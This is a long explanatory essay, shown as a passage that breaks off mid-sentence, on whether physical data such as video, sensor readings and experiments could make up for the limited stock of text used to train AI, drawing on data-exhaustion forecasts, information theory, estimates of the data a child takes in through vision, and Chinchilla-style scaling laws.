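# Is the physical world an unlimited source of data for AI?

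## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learned mostly from text that people had published on the internet, and that text is finite. Several researchers and companies therefore want AI systems to learn from physical data as well, including images, video, sensor readings, robot trials and the results of experiments. The physical world can seem an unlimited source of data for AI because it keeps producing new things to observe for as long as anyone looks.

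### The claim at its strongest

The case begins with demand for training text growing faster than supply. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the text on the indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year, while the datasets behind notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI, the research institute where several of them work, puts the growth of language datasets at 3.7-fold a year. Even at 2.4-fold, demand would rise more than 6,000-fold in a decade, while supply would rise at most 2.6-fold. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

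Observation seems to have no such limit. A camera on a street corner records something new every second. A robot that drops a cup produces a measurement nobody had before, and a chemist who mixes two untried compounds gets a result that isn't on any website. So a developer who runs short of text can keep collecting new data from the physical world.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the part of the claim about text famous at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver in December 2024. He said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data before any fine-tuning, "will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing but the data does not, since "we have but one internet". Dastin (2024) covered the talk for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. The Decoder reported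 that Sutskever also compared data to fossil fuel and spoke of "peak data". The ways forward he listed were AI agents, synthetic data (examples that AI systems generate) and more computation when a model answers. He did not list the physical world, and Dastin attributes the interest in real-world data to "other scientists".

Sutskever's talk is now dated. Training sets kept growing for at least some months after it. Tramel's table of training runs lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout at about 40 trillion tokens (the word pieces a model reads) in April 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models at 36 trillion in May. Villalobos and colleagues had put the largest datasets of 2024 at around 10 trillion. But these totals can include repeated or machine-written text, so they don't show that the stock of human writing was larger than Sutskever thought.

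Periodic Labs, a start-up that builds autonomous laboratories, argued in its 2025 launch statement that the internet is finite, so experiments must supply new data. *AI Scientists in the Lab*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the company's claim that a single experiment can yield gigabytes of data "that exists nowhere else". Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025) relays the premise that leading models had already exhausted the internet's text, about 10 trillion tokens. That figure looks more like the size of one large training set than the size of the web. Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate for the indexed web is about fifty times higher, before any filtering for quality.

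Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025 to found the company AMI Labs, has a different complaint that would hold even if text never ran out. "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," he told anneliesgamble in *AI for the Real World*. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text. He wants systems that learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, according to Brown University (2026), and that form a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and what its own actions would change. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the start-up World Labs, has a similar aim. In an essay quoted by O'Brien (2026) in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, she writes that world models learn "the statistical structure of space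 and time", while language models learn that of text.

Periodic, AMI and World Labs all raise money on the promise of physical data, and anneliesgamble's interview describes AMI as a portfolio company of the investor Zetta. These financial interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't imply that the companies are wrong.

### How a language model learns

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each usually a word or a piece of one. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a token in English is about 0.8 words. Software can also turn images and video into tokens, using small patches or numerical codes instead of word pieces.

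Training then consists of guessing the next word, correcting the error, and repeating this billions of times, as WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* (2025) describes for a general audience. The model takes a stretch of text, say "The cup fell off the table and", and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "broke" a probability of one in four. The training program checks which token actually came next. If it was "broke", the program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that "broke" would get a slightly higher probability in that context. Nobody tells the model about cups or gravity, and it picks up whatever it does about them because that makes the next token easier to predict.

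The standard measure of how well this is going is the loss, the model's average surprise at the next token. If the model gave the true token a probability $q$, its surprise is $-\log_2 q$ bits. A token that had one chance in two costs 1 bit, "broke" at one in four costs 2 bits, and a token at one in 1,024 costs 10. Over a text of $N$ tokens the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

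where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and the bar means "given everything before it". Lower is better. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead and give the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For example, Tramel's table lists OLMo 2 32B, a model from the research institute Allen AI, with 32 billion parameters and up to 6 trillion tokens of training. The model went through its data about one and a half times, so it had roughly 4 trillion unique tokens. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which for this model gives $6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (6 \times 10^{12})$, or a little over $10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of, xAI's Grok 4, used about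 $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 400 times as much. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is why the slow growth of text is a problem.

Next-word prediction works for text partly because the vocabulary is finite, as LeCun explains in a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A model can't know which word comes next, but it can assign a probability to each candidate. Nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to every possible next frame of a video. LeCun concludes that a model of the physical world shouldn't try to predict every pixel, though other developers disagree. Either way, a large supply of video doesn't by itself provide more of the kind of training that worked for text.

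### Bits, entropy and a coin

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The result of a fair coin flip, for example, is one bit. Eight bits make a byte, the unit used to measure file sizes.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, gave a formula for the average information in the outcomes of any source. He named it entropy:

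$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the true probability of outcome $i$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy measures how hard the outcomes are to predict, and so how much space it takes to record them. It is also a floor under the loss. However good a model becomes, its average surprise can't fall below the entropy of whatever it is predicting. Only the gap between the two is open to learning.

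A record of a million fair coin flips holds a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, and no compression method will reliably make it smaller. It contains as much raw information as a file of that size can hold, but a model trained on it can learn only that the coin is fair. A model that starts without knowing this can estimate the share of heads from the flips so far, and after 400 flips its estimate is typically within two or three percentage points of the true value. At that stage, encoding each flip using the model's predictions takes an average of about 0.002 bits more than the unavoidable 1 bit. Over all million flips, this excess adds up to about 10 bits. Half of it comes from the first thousand flips, so the other 999,000 are nearly worthless as training data.

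The million recorded flips would be useful to someone who had bet on flip number 700,000, but they don't help anyone predict the next flip or anything else.

Physical data contains both predictable patterns and noise. In his interview with anneliesgamble, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced upright on a hand. A model can learn that the pen will fall when it is let go. But the direction of the fall depends on tremors too small for the camera to pick up, so a thousand more videos of falling pens won't help the model predict it. AMI Labs acknowledges the general point in its description of its work, writing that "much of real-world sensor data is unpredictable". Structural information is the part of the data that is pattern rather than noise, and the size of a dataset in gigabytes doesn't show how large that part is.

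### Four questions in place of one

The coin flips exist, and recording them costs next to nothing, and still they fail as a source of learning. "Information can exist without being usable by the system," as Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, puts it, writing about robots and company data. "Is the physical world an unlimited source of data?" therefore runs together four questions, and different kinds of evidence bear on each:

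1. Does more physical information exist than AI systems have used so far?
2. Can people or machines record it at a cost they can bear?
3. Does the record contain structure that a model can learn?
4. Does learning that structure make the model more capable at anything people care about?

The physical world may well contain an enormous amount of data, and physics can establish whether it does, but that tells a developer little about the cost of collecting it. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue points out that much knowledge was never published and sits inside organisations, in the physical world or in people's heads. He estimates that AI developers already pay outside vendors roughly 7 billion dollars a year for data, and he expects that to exceed 100 billion by 2030. He is mostly concerned with skilled work and undocumented procedures, but the same holds for measurements that nobody has made.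 Developers got web data cheaply because millions of people had already put it online for their own reasons, whereas somebody has to pay for the instrument and wait for the result to get a new measurement.

Learning more structure from data also does not necessarily make a model more capable. A model could learn to predict very well how the leaves of one particular tree move in the wind, which would lower its loss on videos of that tree without necessarily improving anything else. On a larger scale, physical data might make robots much better at handling objects without improving a model's mathematics. LeCun himself makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks language models do well because the work is mostly manipulating symbols. Anyone citing evidence of a gain therefore has to state what improved.

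"Unlimited" can also mean two things. A supply is unbounded if it has no finite limit. It is effectively unlimited if it has a limit, but money, time or compute would run out first. Even an unbounded supply can be a bottleneck if it arrives too slowly. A street camera that ran forever would produce endless footage, but only one year of it per year, so it couldn't keep up with a developer who needs twice as much data next year.

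Whether a finite supply is effectively unlimited depends on how fast demand grows. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock a thousand times the size of the largest one would last about eight years. At 3.7-fold, it would last just over five. But Villalobos and colleagues note that such growth couldn't continue indefinitely even if the data never ran out, because it has been driven by growing compute. The supply of physical data would limit developers only if it were smaller than the amount they could afford to collect and train on.

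## How much text exists, and how much sensory data

### Public text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of public text by multiplying the number of web pages by the average amount of text on a page. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines can reach. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, but it reports how many pages contain a given word. Suppose "lantern" appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages with the word. The index should then hold about 250 billion pages. The researchers repeated this calculation for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, so the 95% range runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

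An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, leaving aside the code behind it, and a token takes up about four bytes. That gives

$$\frac{2.5\times10^{11}\ \text{pages}\times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes per page}}{4\ \text{bytes per token}}\approx 4.4\times10^{14}\ \text{tokens},$$

or 440 trillion. The published figure is a little higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation that varies all three inputs within their margins of error. Its 95% range is 130 to 2,100 trillion. A second estimate starts from the number of internet users and how much each of them writes, and arrives at about 3,100 trillion tokens. It includes material that search engines can't see, such as posts behind a login, so it works as an upper bound on the first.

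Most of this text isn't worth training on. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues rely on, the best model came from about a tenth of the raw web data, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. They assume that developers can use 10 to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. Training on the same text several times raises the estimate, though each pass helps less. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could be worth 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper end to 5 because larger gains would take an impractical number of passes.

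Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens of text and counting it three times, for instance, gives about 300 trillion, the central estimate from Villalobos and colleagues. Their 90% range is 100 to 1,000 trillion. These figures are for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would help as much as the repeated text does. The unique text behind the central estimate is closer to 100 trillion tokens, only about two and a half times the total that Tramel's table lists for Llama 4 Scout.

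The first version of the forecast, from 2022, was more pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and image data between 2030 and 2060. They estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. It rose by another factor of two to five with the finding that models can train on the same text several times.

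So the supply grew mainly because developers had learned to use more of the web, which had hardly changed itself. The stock went up about thirtyfold, but the expected date for using it all moved only four years, from 2024 (the date the later paper's summary gives for the old forecast) to 2028. That is about the delay one would expect if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year.

### Whether the forecast is holding

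The 2028 date is a median, and Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. To get it, they averaged two projections of demand. One extends the past growth of training sets from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from the compute that developers will be able to afford. At six operations per parameter per token, and about 20 tokens per parameter for the best use of compute, a training run of $C$ operations needs

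$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

tokens. The stock of text runs out at about $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP. It runs out sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. Fivefold overtraining moves the date to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025.

Developers' disclosures so far roughly match the central forecast. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens gives 24 trillion for 2025 and 58 trillion for 2026. The two runs from spring 2025 in Tramel's table were ahead of that, at 36 and 40 trillion, although their totals may include repeated or machine-written text. Calculating from compute gives a similar date. Putting Grok 4's $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP into the formula gives about 41 trillion tokens, if all that compute went into pre-training. Reaching $5\times10^{28}$ requires a hundredfold increase, which at fivefold a year would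 take just under three years from Grok 4's release in 2025. The hundredfold overtraining scenario looks wrong, because it would have required training sets of around 300 trillion tokens in 2025, and no known training set came near that.

These checks are indirect. OpenAI and Google didn't publish the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues had to infer those from compute too. No one outside the companies knows whether any developer reached the limit in 2026, the first year of the forecast window.

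The forecast also includes text that developers can't get. Publishers can block the programs that collect web pages, or sue. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* argued in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total volume by much. Few bloggers have the means to sue, and big publishers can sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media had already done with OpenAI. But Epoch AI expected restrictions to fall hardest on books and reputable news outlets, so developers could lose some of the best text even if they lost little of the 300 trillion tokens.

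Using all the private text that exists would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will gain even that much time, since using private messages would violate people's privacy, the quality is probably low, and competing companies hold the text. Facebook's three billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, which comes to some 100 trillion tokens over a decade. Villalobos and colleagues scaled up from Facebook and three other platforms by their shares of web traffic, and estimated that the closed part of the web holds about 760 trillion tokens. Messaging apps hold more than 1,000 trillion. Hiring people to write wouldn't solve the shortage either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

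LeCun has proposed a plan called Tapestry for using private data without collecting it. Each country, company or university would train a model on its own data and send only the resulting parameters to a central server, which would average them, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. This could ease the problem of fragmentation, but it is still a plan, and averaging parameters wouldn't make chat messages more informative.

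### Pictures and video

Pictures and video are the physical data that developers can already get in bulk. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 10 trillion pictures, assuming that people took around a trillion a year for a decade. For video, it started from roughly 14 billion YouTube uploads averaging just over ten minutes each, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total, and rounded up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet.

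Even the raw count is uncertain. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the total amount of video can't be much larger than YouTube. A few months earlier, Villalobos and colleagues had divided YouTube's total by 7% to estimate all the video on the web, which gave a figure about fourteen times YouTube's. They also seem to have made an arithmetic error. A trillion seconds of uploads a year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, comes to 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. The higher figure would raise the total for all web video from 1,350 trillion tokens to about 4,000 trillion. At past growth rates, even that would delay a shortage by only two or three years.

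The conversion into text tokens matters much more. Chameleon-34B, a text-and-image model, turns each picture into 1,024 tokens. A more compact encoder uses only 32, which Epoch AI counts as 22 text tokens because they come from a smaller dictionary than text models use. Epoch AI applies the same figure to a second of video and gives a plausible range of 2 to 290. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30, a midpoint between an estimate of at least three text tokens' worth of information per picture and the hundreds of tokens that image encoders often use.

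| Tokens per picture or second of video | Where the figure comes from | Total for 10 trillion pictures and 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of the range from Epoch AI | 40 trillion |
| 22 | Central guess from Epoch AI | 440 trillion |
| 30 | Villalobos and colleagues | 600 trillion |
| 290 | High end of the range from Epoch AI | 5,800 trillion |
| 1,024 | Chameleon-34B's encoding | 20,500 trillion |

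With the lowest figure, all the pictures and video on the internet amount to one training set the size of Llama 4 Scout's. With the highest, the same files amount to forty times the text on the indexed web.

No single conversion is correct, because different encoders keep different things. Redrawing a picture in detail takes many tokens, while a few may be enough to tell that it shows a dog on a beach. The number of tokens determines how much compute a model spends on the picture, but is a poor measure of how much the model learns from it. Villalobos and colleagues raise the possibility that most of the useful information in video is in the spoken words. People speak at no more than four or five tokens a second, so in that case ten trillion seconds of video would be equivalent to at most 50 trillion tokens.

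After adding text and audio, and allowing for quality and repetition, Epoch AI concluded that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030. The upper end requires generous assumptions. It starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 40 trillion pictures and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6,000 trillion. That total doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80%, and models train on the remainder ten times. Epoch AI estimated that this range would support training runs of $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP. Grok 4 used less than a hundredth of the lower amount of compute, so developers had not yet tested the forecast at that scale.

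People could also record far more than they have put online. Manufacturers made about seven billion camera sensors in 2020. Recording non-stop for a year, these would have produced $2\times10^{17}$ seconds of video, more than a thousand times what Villalobos and colleagues estimate the web holds. At 30 tokens a second, that video would contain about 20,000 times as many tokens as the effective stock of text. Possible footage is therefore effectively unlimited for at least a decade, even if training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year.

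A count like this can shrink greatly once duplicates are removed, as with genetic data. Astronomy and genomics together produce several million terabytes a year, which Villalobos and colleagues convert into about $10^{18}$ tokens without adjusting for repetition. But no more than 0.4% of the human genome varies between people, so the second million genomes mostly repeat the first. Epoch AI estimates that the world's gene and protein databases contain only tens of trillions of tokens without the duplicates, less than its estimates for text or images.

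### What a four-year-old sees

LeCun's comparison between a child and a language model avoids the conversion into tokens by counting bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

$$16{,}000\ \text{h}\times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h}\times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s}\approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

through the eyes. In the 2026 talk that The Next Web covered, LeCun put all the text on the internet at about $10^{14}$ bytes as well, enough to keep a reader busy for 400,000 years. That is low for the whole internet. The page count from Villalobos and colleagues implies about $1.75\times10^{15}$ bytes on the indexed web alone. It does fit the text used for one large model, since $10^{14}$ bytes is about 25 trillion tokens.

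LeCun used to claim that a child takes in far more data than a language model. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which gave $10^{15}$ bytes for the child against $2\times10^{13}$ for a language model. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, summarises the same argument, concluding that the child has seen 50 times more data than the biggest models. Since then, the estimate for the eyes has fallen tenfold and the one for text has risen fivefold, which together reduce the ratio from 50 to one.

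The newer figure for the eyes has better support. For *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues played films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the signals of ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Depending on its type, a cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second. A guinea pig has about 100,000 of these fibres per eye, so each eye sends about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, and Live Science reports that the team estimated its output at roughly 10 million bits a second. Two eyes would then send about 2.5 megabytes a second, slightly more than LeCun now assumes. The calculation treats every cell as independent, but the signals of neighbouring cells partly overlap, so the true amount of information must be lower.

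*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a ceiling of 100 million bits a second for each optic nerve, which assumes that strong stimuli drive all the fibres hard at once. That is close to LeCun's earlier figure, so he seems to have treated something like the nerve's maximum capacity as its normal traffic. *The restless brain* puts the output of the retina much lower, at a million bits a second, of which 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex.

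| Where one measures | Bits per second | Bytes in 16,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sensing cone cells, both eyes (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 billion | $2\times10^{16}$ |
| Optic nerves at full capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | $1.4\times10^{15}$ |
| Optic nerves, natural scenes (Koch and colleagues, scaled to people) | about 20 million | $1.4\times10^{14}$ |
| Output of the retina, low estimate (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | $7\times10^{12}$ |
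| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | $7\times10^{10}$ |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | $7\times10^{7}$ |

The same difficulty arises in the online forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*. It first put visual data over 30 years at 153 petabytes, based on signals at the light receptors. A commenter objected that the optic nerves carry only 1 to 10 million bits a second. The author recalculated using the top of that range and got 0.78 petabytes, about 200 times less.

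LeCun's comparison has another weakness, which works against him. Koch and colleagues measured information, with the noise taken out, whereas $10^{14}$ bytes is the raw size of the text. A character of English normally takes up 8 bits of storage but has only about 1 bit of entropy, because English is so predictable. Measured as information, the text shrinks to about $1.25\times10^{13}$ bytes. The child then receives between about half as much information as the language model, on the lowest estimate for the retina, and about ten times as much. The claim of rough equality is therefore reasonable as an order of magnitude, but the claim of a factor of 50 is not.

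The last row of the table is much smaller because it measures the information people use in a task, rather than the signals their senses send to the brain. A skilled typist copying a manuscript makes about 10 keystrokes a second, each carrying about 1 bit. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in very different tasks. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 12 bits a second. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards reached 18 bits a second, and a few tasks, such as reading and recognising objects, ranged from 28 to 50. At 10 bits a second, four years of waking life come to 72 megabytes, less than two-millionths of the traffic in the optic nerves.

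A child may still learn from more than 72 megabytes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key someone hits, but not how hard they hit it. A child who watches a ball roll under a sofa isn't performing a task, but may still learn that the ball continues to exist.

Zheng and Meister answer this with the case of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw only edges within a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the full 180. Even if their brains absorbed this change perfectly, it amounts to $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. A few bits can also describe the usual mix of colours and of fine and coarse detail in natural scenes. This is a good argument that the early visual system can learn very little from millions of images. It doesn't cover what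 a child learns about particular faces, rooms, tools and the way things fall, which matters more for LeCun's argument.

LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant and regards that as an advantage. In Le's summary, redundancy is "precisely what you need" for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data from the rest. If each video frame were unrelated to the one before, a model would have nothing to predict, and the footage would be as useless as the million coin flips. A film of a rolling ball is mostly redundant because the ball moves in a regular way, which a model can learn.

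This is a sound reply to the claim that redundant data is worthless. But it weakens the argument from the byte count, because the count includes the same regularity every time it appears. One commenter on the forum post notes that another look at the bedroom wall adds almost nothing to one's understanding. A four-year-old has spent much of those 16,000 hours looking at the same few rooms.

A child hears very little language by comparison. *AI Learning Efficiency* puts the upper limit at 105 million words over four years, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. A model trained on 25 trillion tokens has read nearly 200,000 times as many. LeCun would say that vision makes up the difference. Alternatively, children may start with a better learning system, though the forum's contributors disagree about how to count that. One compares evolution to pre-training over millions of years,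 while another says it is closer to a search for a good network design, since it doesn't pass on what earlier generations learned.

Developers have access to far more video than a young child ever sees. YouTube users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, so half an hour of uploads is as long as everything a four-year-old has seen. The 10 trillion seconds in Epoch AI's estimate are more than 170,000 times as long. If AI systems still lack a young child's grasp of the physical world, too few hours of video can't be the reason. LeCun mostly blames the attempt to predict every pixel.

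## How scaling laws treat a limited supply of data

Researchers can use scaling laws to predict how much better a model would be if it were trained on all 300 trillion tokens of text. These formulas relate a model's loss to its size and its amount of training data. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to models they haven't trained yet.

### The Chinchilla law

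The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Then they fitted

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained according to its results.

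$E$ is the irreducible loss. It remains even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because the text so far rarely determines the next word. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by having too small a model, which can't represent every pattern in the text. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by having too little data, since even a huge model can't learn a pattern it has hardly seen. Each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of this last term, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

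The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss. They fitted the same formula to these points and got quite different constants. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the constants were wrong because the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. The original paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

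Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. The refitted law gives it an irreducible loss of 1.82 nats, plus about 0.08 nats from the model's limited size and about 0.08 nats from its limited data. More than nine-tenths of the predicted loss is therefore irreducible.

The law is more reliable for dividing compute between parameters and data than for predicting the loss of a much larger model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the division derived from the law holds up well when the method changes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the law to training runs that used little compute, then used it to predict the loss of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

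Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that every token is fresh. Their law makes the same prediction for training ten times on one trillion tokens as for training once on ten trillion. So the original law can predict how much a model would improve with more text, but it can't describe what happens when the text runs out.

### What twenty times more text would add

Suppose a developer goes from 15 trillion tokens, about the size of a large training set in 2024, to the full 300 trillion. With the refitted constants, the data term falls from

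$$\frac{2085.43}{(1.5\times10^{13})^{0.3658}}\approx 0.032\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{2085.43}{(3\times10^{14})^{0.3658}}\approx 0.011\ \text{nats}.$$

The original constants leave more to gain:

| Constants | $E$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | At 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
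| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

Twenty times as much text therefore lowers the loss by 0.02 nats with the refitted constants or 0.05 with the printed ones, which is between 1 and 3% of the total loss.

Small differences in loss can matter. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and a quarter of the data. Under the refitted law, the two models' losses differ by less than 0.03 nats. Loss is also an average over tokens, so a gain of 0.02 nats could come from a tiny improvement on every token or from an improvement of a full nat on one token in fifty.

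The larger problem is that these constants come from experiments whose largest training set had 500 billion tokens, 600 times fewer than 300 trillion. The standard error of $E$ in the refit is 0.03 nats, about as much as the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens. With the printed constants, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 1.77 on 15 trillion tokens, whereas with the refitted ones no amount of text would bring the loss below 1.82.

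Still, both versions suggest that a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has already gained most of what it can from text of the same kind, at least as measured by average loss.

### Why the law can't rate a new kind of data

That conclusion doesn't carry over to physical data, because the constants are specific to one kind of data. Even a different selection of web pages can change them. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to small models trained on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text, and on FineWeb-Edu, which is more heavily filtered. The irreducible loss was 1.84 nats for FineWeb and 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu. This difference is at least three times the gain from twenty times more text in the calculation above. The lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that FineWeb-Edu makes models more capable, since heavily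 filtered pages may be easier to predict.

Video has its own irreducible loss, $B$ and $\beta$. A nat per image token isn't comparable to a nat per word piece, because the two kinds of token cover different amounts of material. A video model might be useless even with a loss close to the irreducible value, or might have learned a great deal about how objects move while its loss is still far above it.

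The Chinchilla law also has no term for one kind of data helping with another, which can happen. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into their models' English training text and found that this could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tasks that involved only natural language. If video helped with text in the same way, the law would not have predicted it. Adding video might even push the loss on text below the fitted $E$. No training data can take the loss below the true entropy of text, but the fitted value is only the level at which the curve for text-trained models seems to flatten out.

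### Repeating the same data

A developer who can't get new data can train on the old data again. To describe this, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced $D$ in the Chinchilla law with the amount of effective data. Suppose that each pass through the data is worth a fixed fraction $q$ of the pass before it. Then $U$ unique tokens, repeated $R$ times after the first pass, are worth

$$D'=U\,(1+q+q^2+\dots+q^R)$$

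fresh ones. If the passes go on for ever, the sum in brackets approaches $1/(1-q)$. Writing $R^*$ for $q/(1-q)$ gives the ceiling

$$D'\to\frac{U}{1-q}=U\,(1+R^*).$$

Muennighoff and colleagues use a smooth approximation with the same ceiling:

$$D'=U+U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right).$$

Their experiments gave $R^*\approx15$, so each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one, and repetition can make a dataset worth at most about 16 times its size. According to the formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data, sixteen passes 10.5 times, and a hundred passes just under 16 times.

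The early part of this curve is well supported. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained once on 178 billion fresh tokens.

With a sixteenfold ceiling, a developer with 100 trillion unique tokens of text could get at most 1,600 trillion effective tokens by repeating them, which would lower the data term in the refitted law only from 0.016 to 0.006 nats. Repetition helps much more where data is scarce, as it is for most languages. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by using larger models and more passes, although this took about 7,000 times as much compute.

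The formula fails when a model overfits. An overfitting model memorises its training text at the expense of general patterns, and its loss on new text rises. In the formula, effective data can level off but never fall, so the predicted loss can't rise with more passes. But some models got worse partway through training, including models that made 44 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out when they fitted the formula.

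### Getting more from a fixed dataset

Overfitting depends partly on how developers train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best model that unlimited compute could produce from 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, extra passes over the data and extra parameters soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the recipe's lowest loss was 3.75 nats.

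The main remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, so it is harder for a model to memorise details that appear once. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. When they also adjusted the number of passes and the size of the training steps, the loss kept falling as the models grew:

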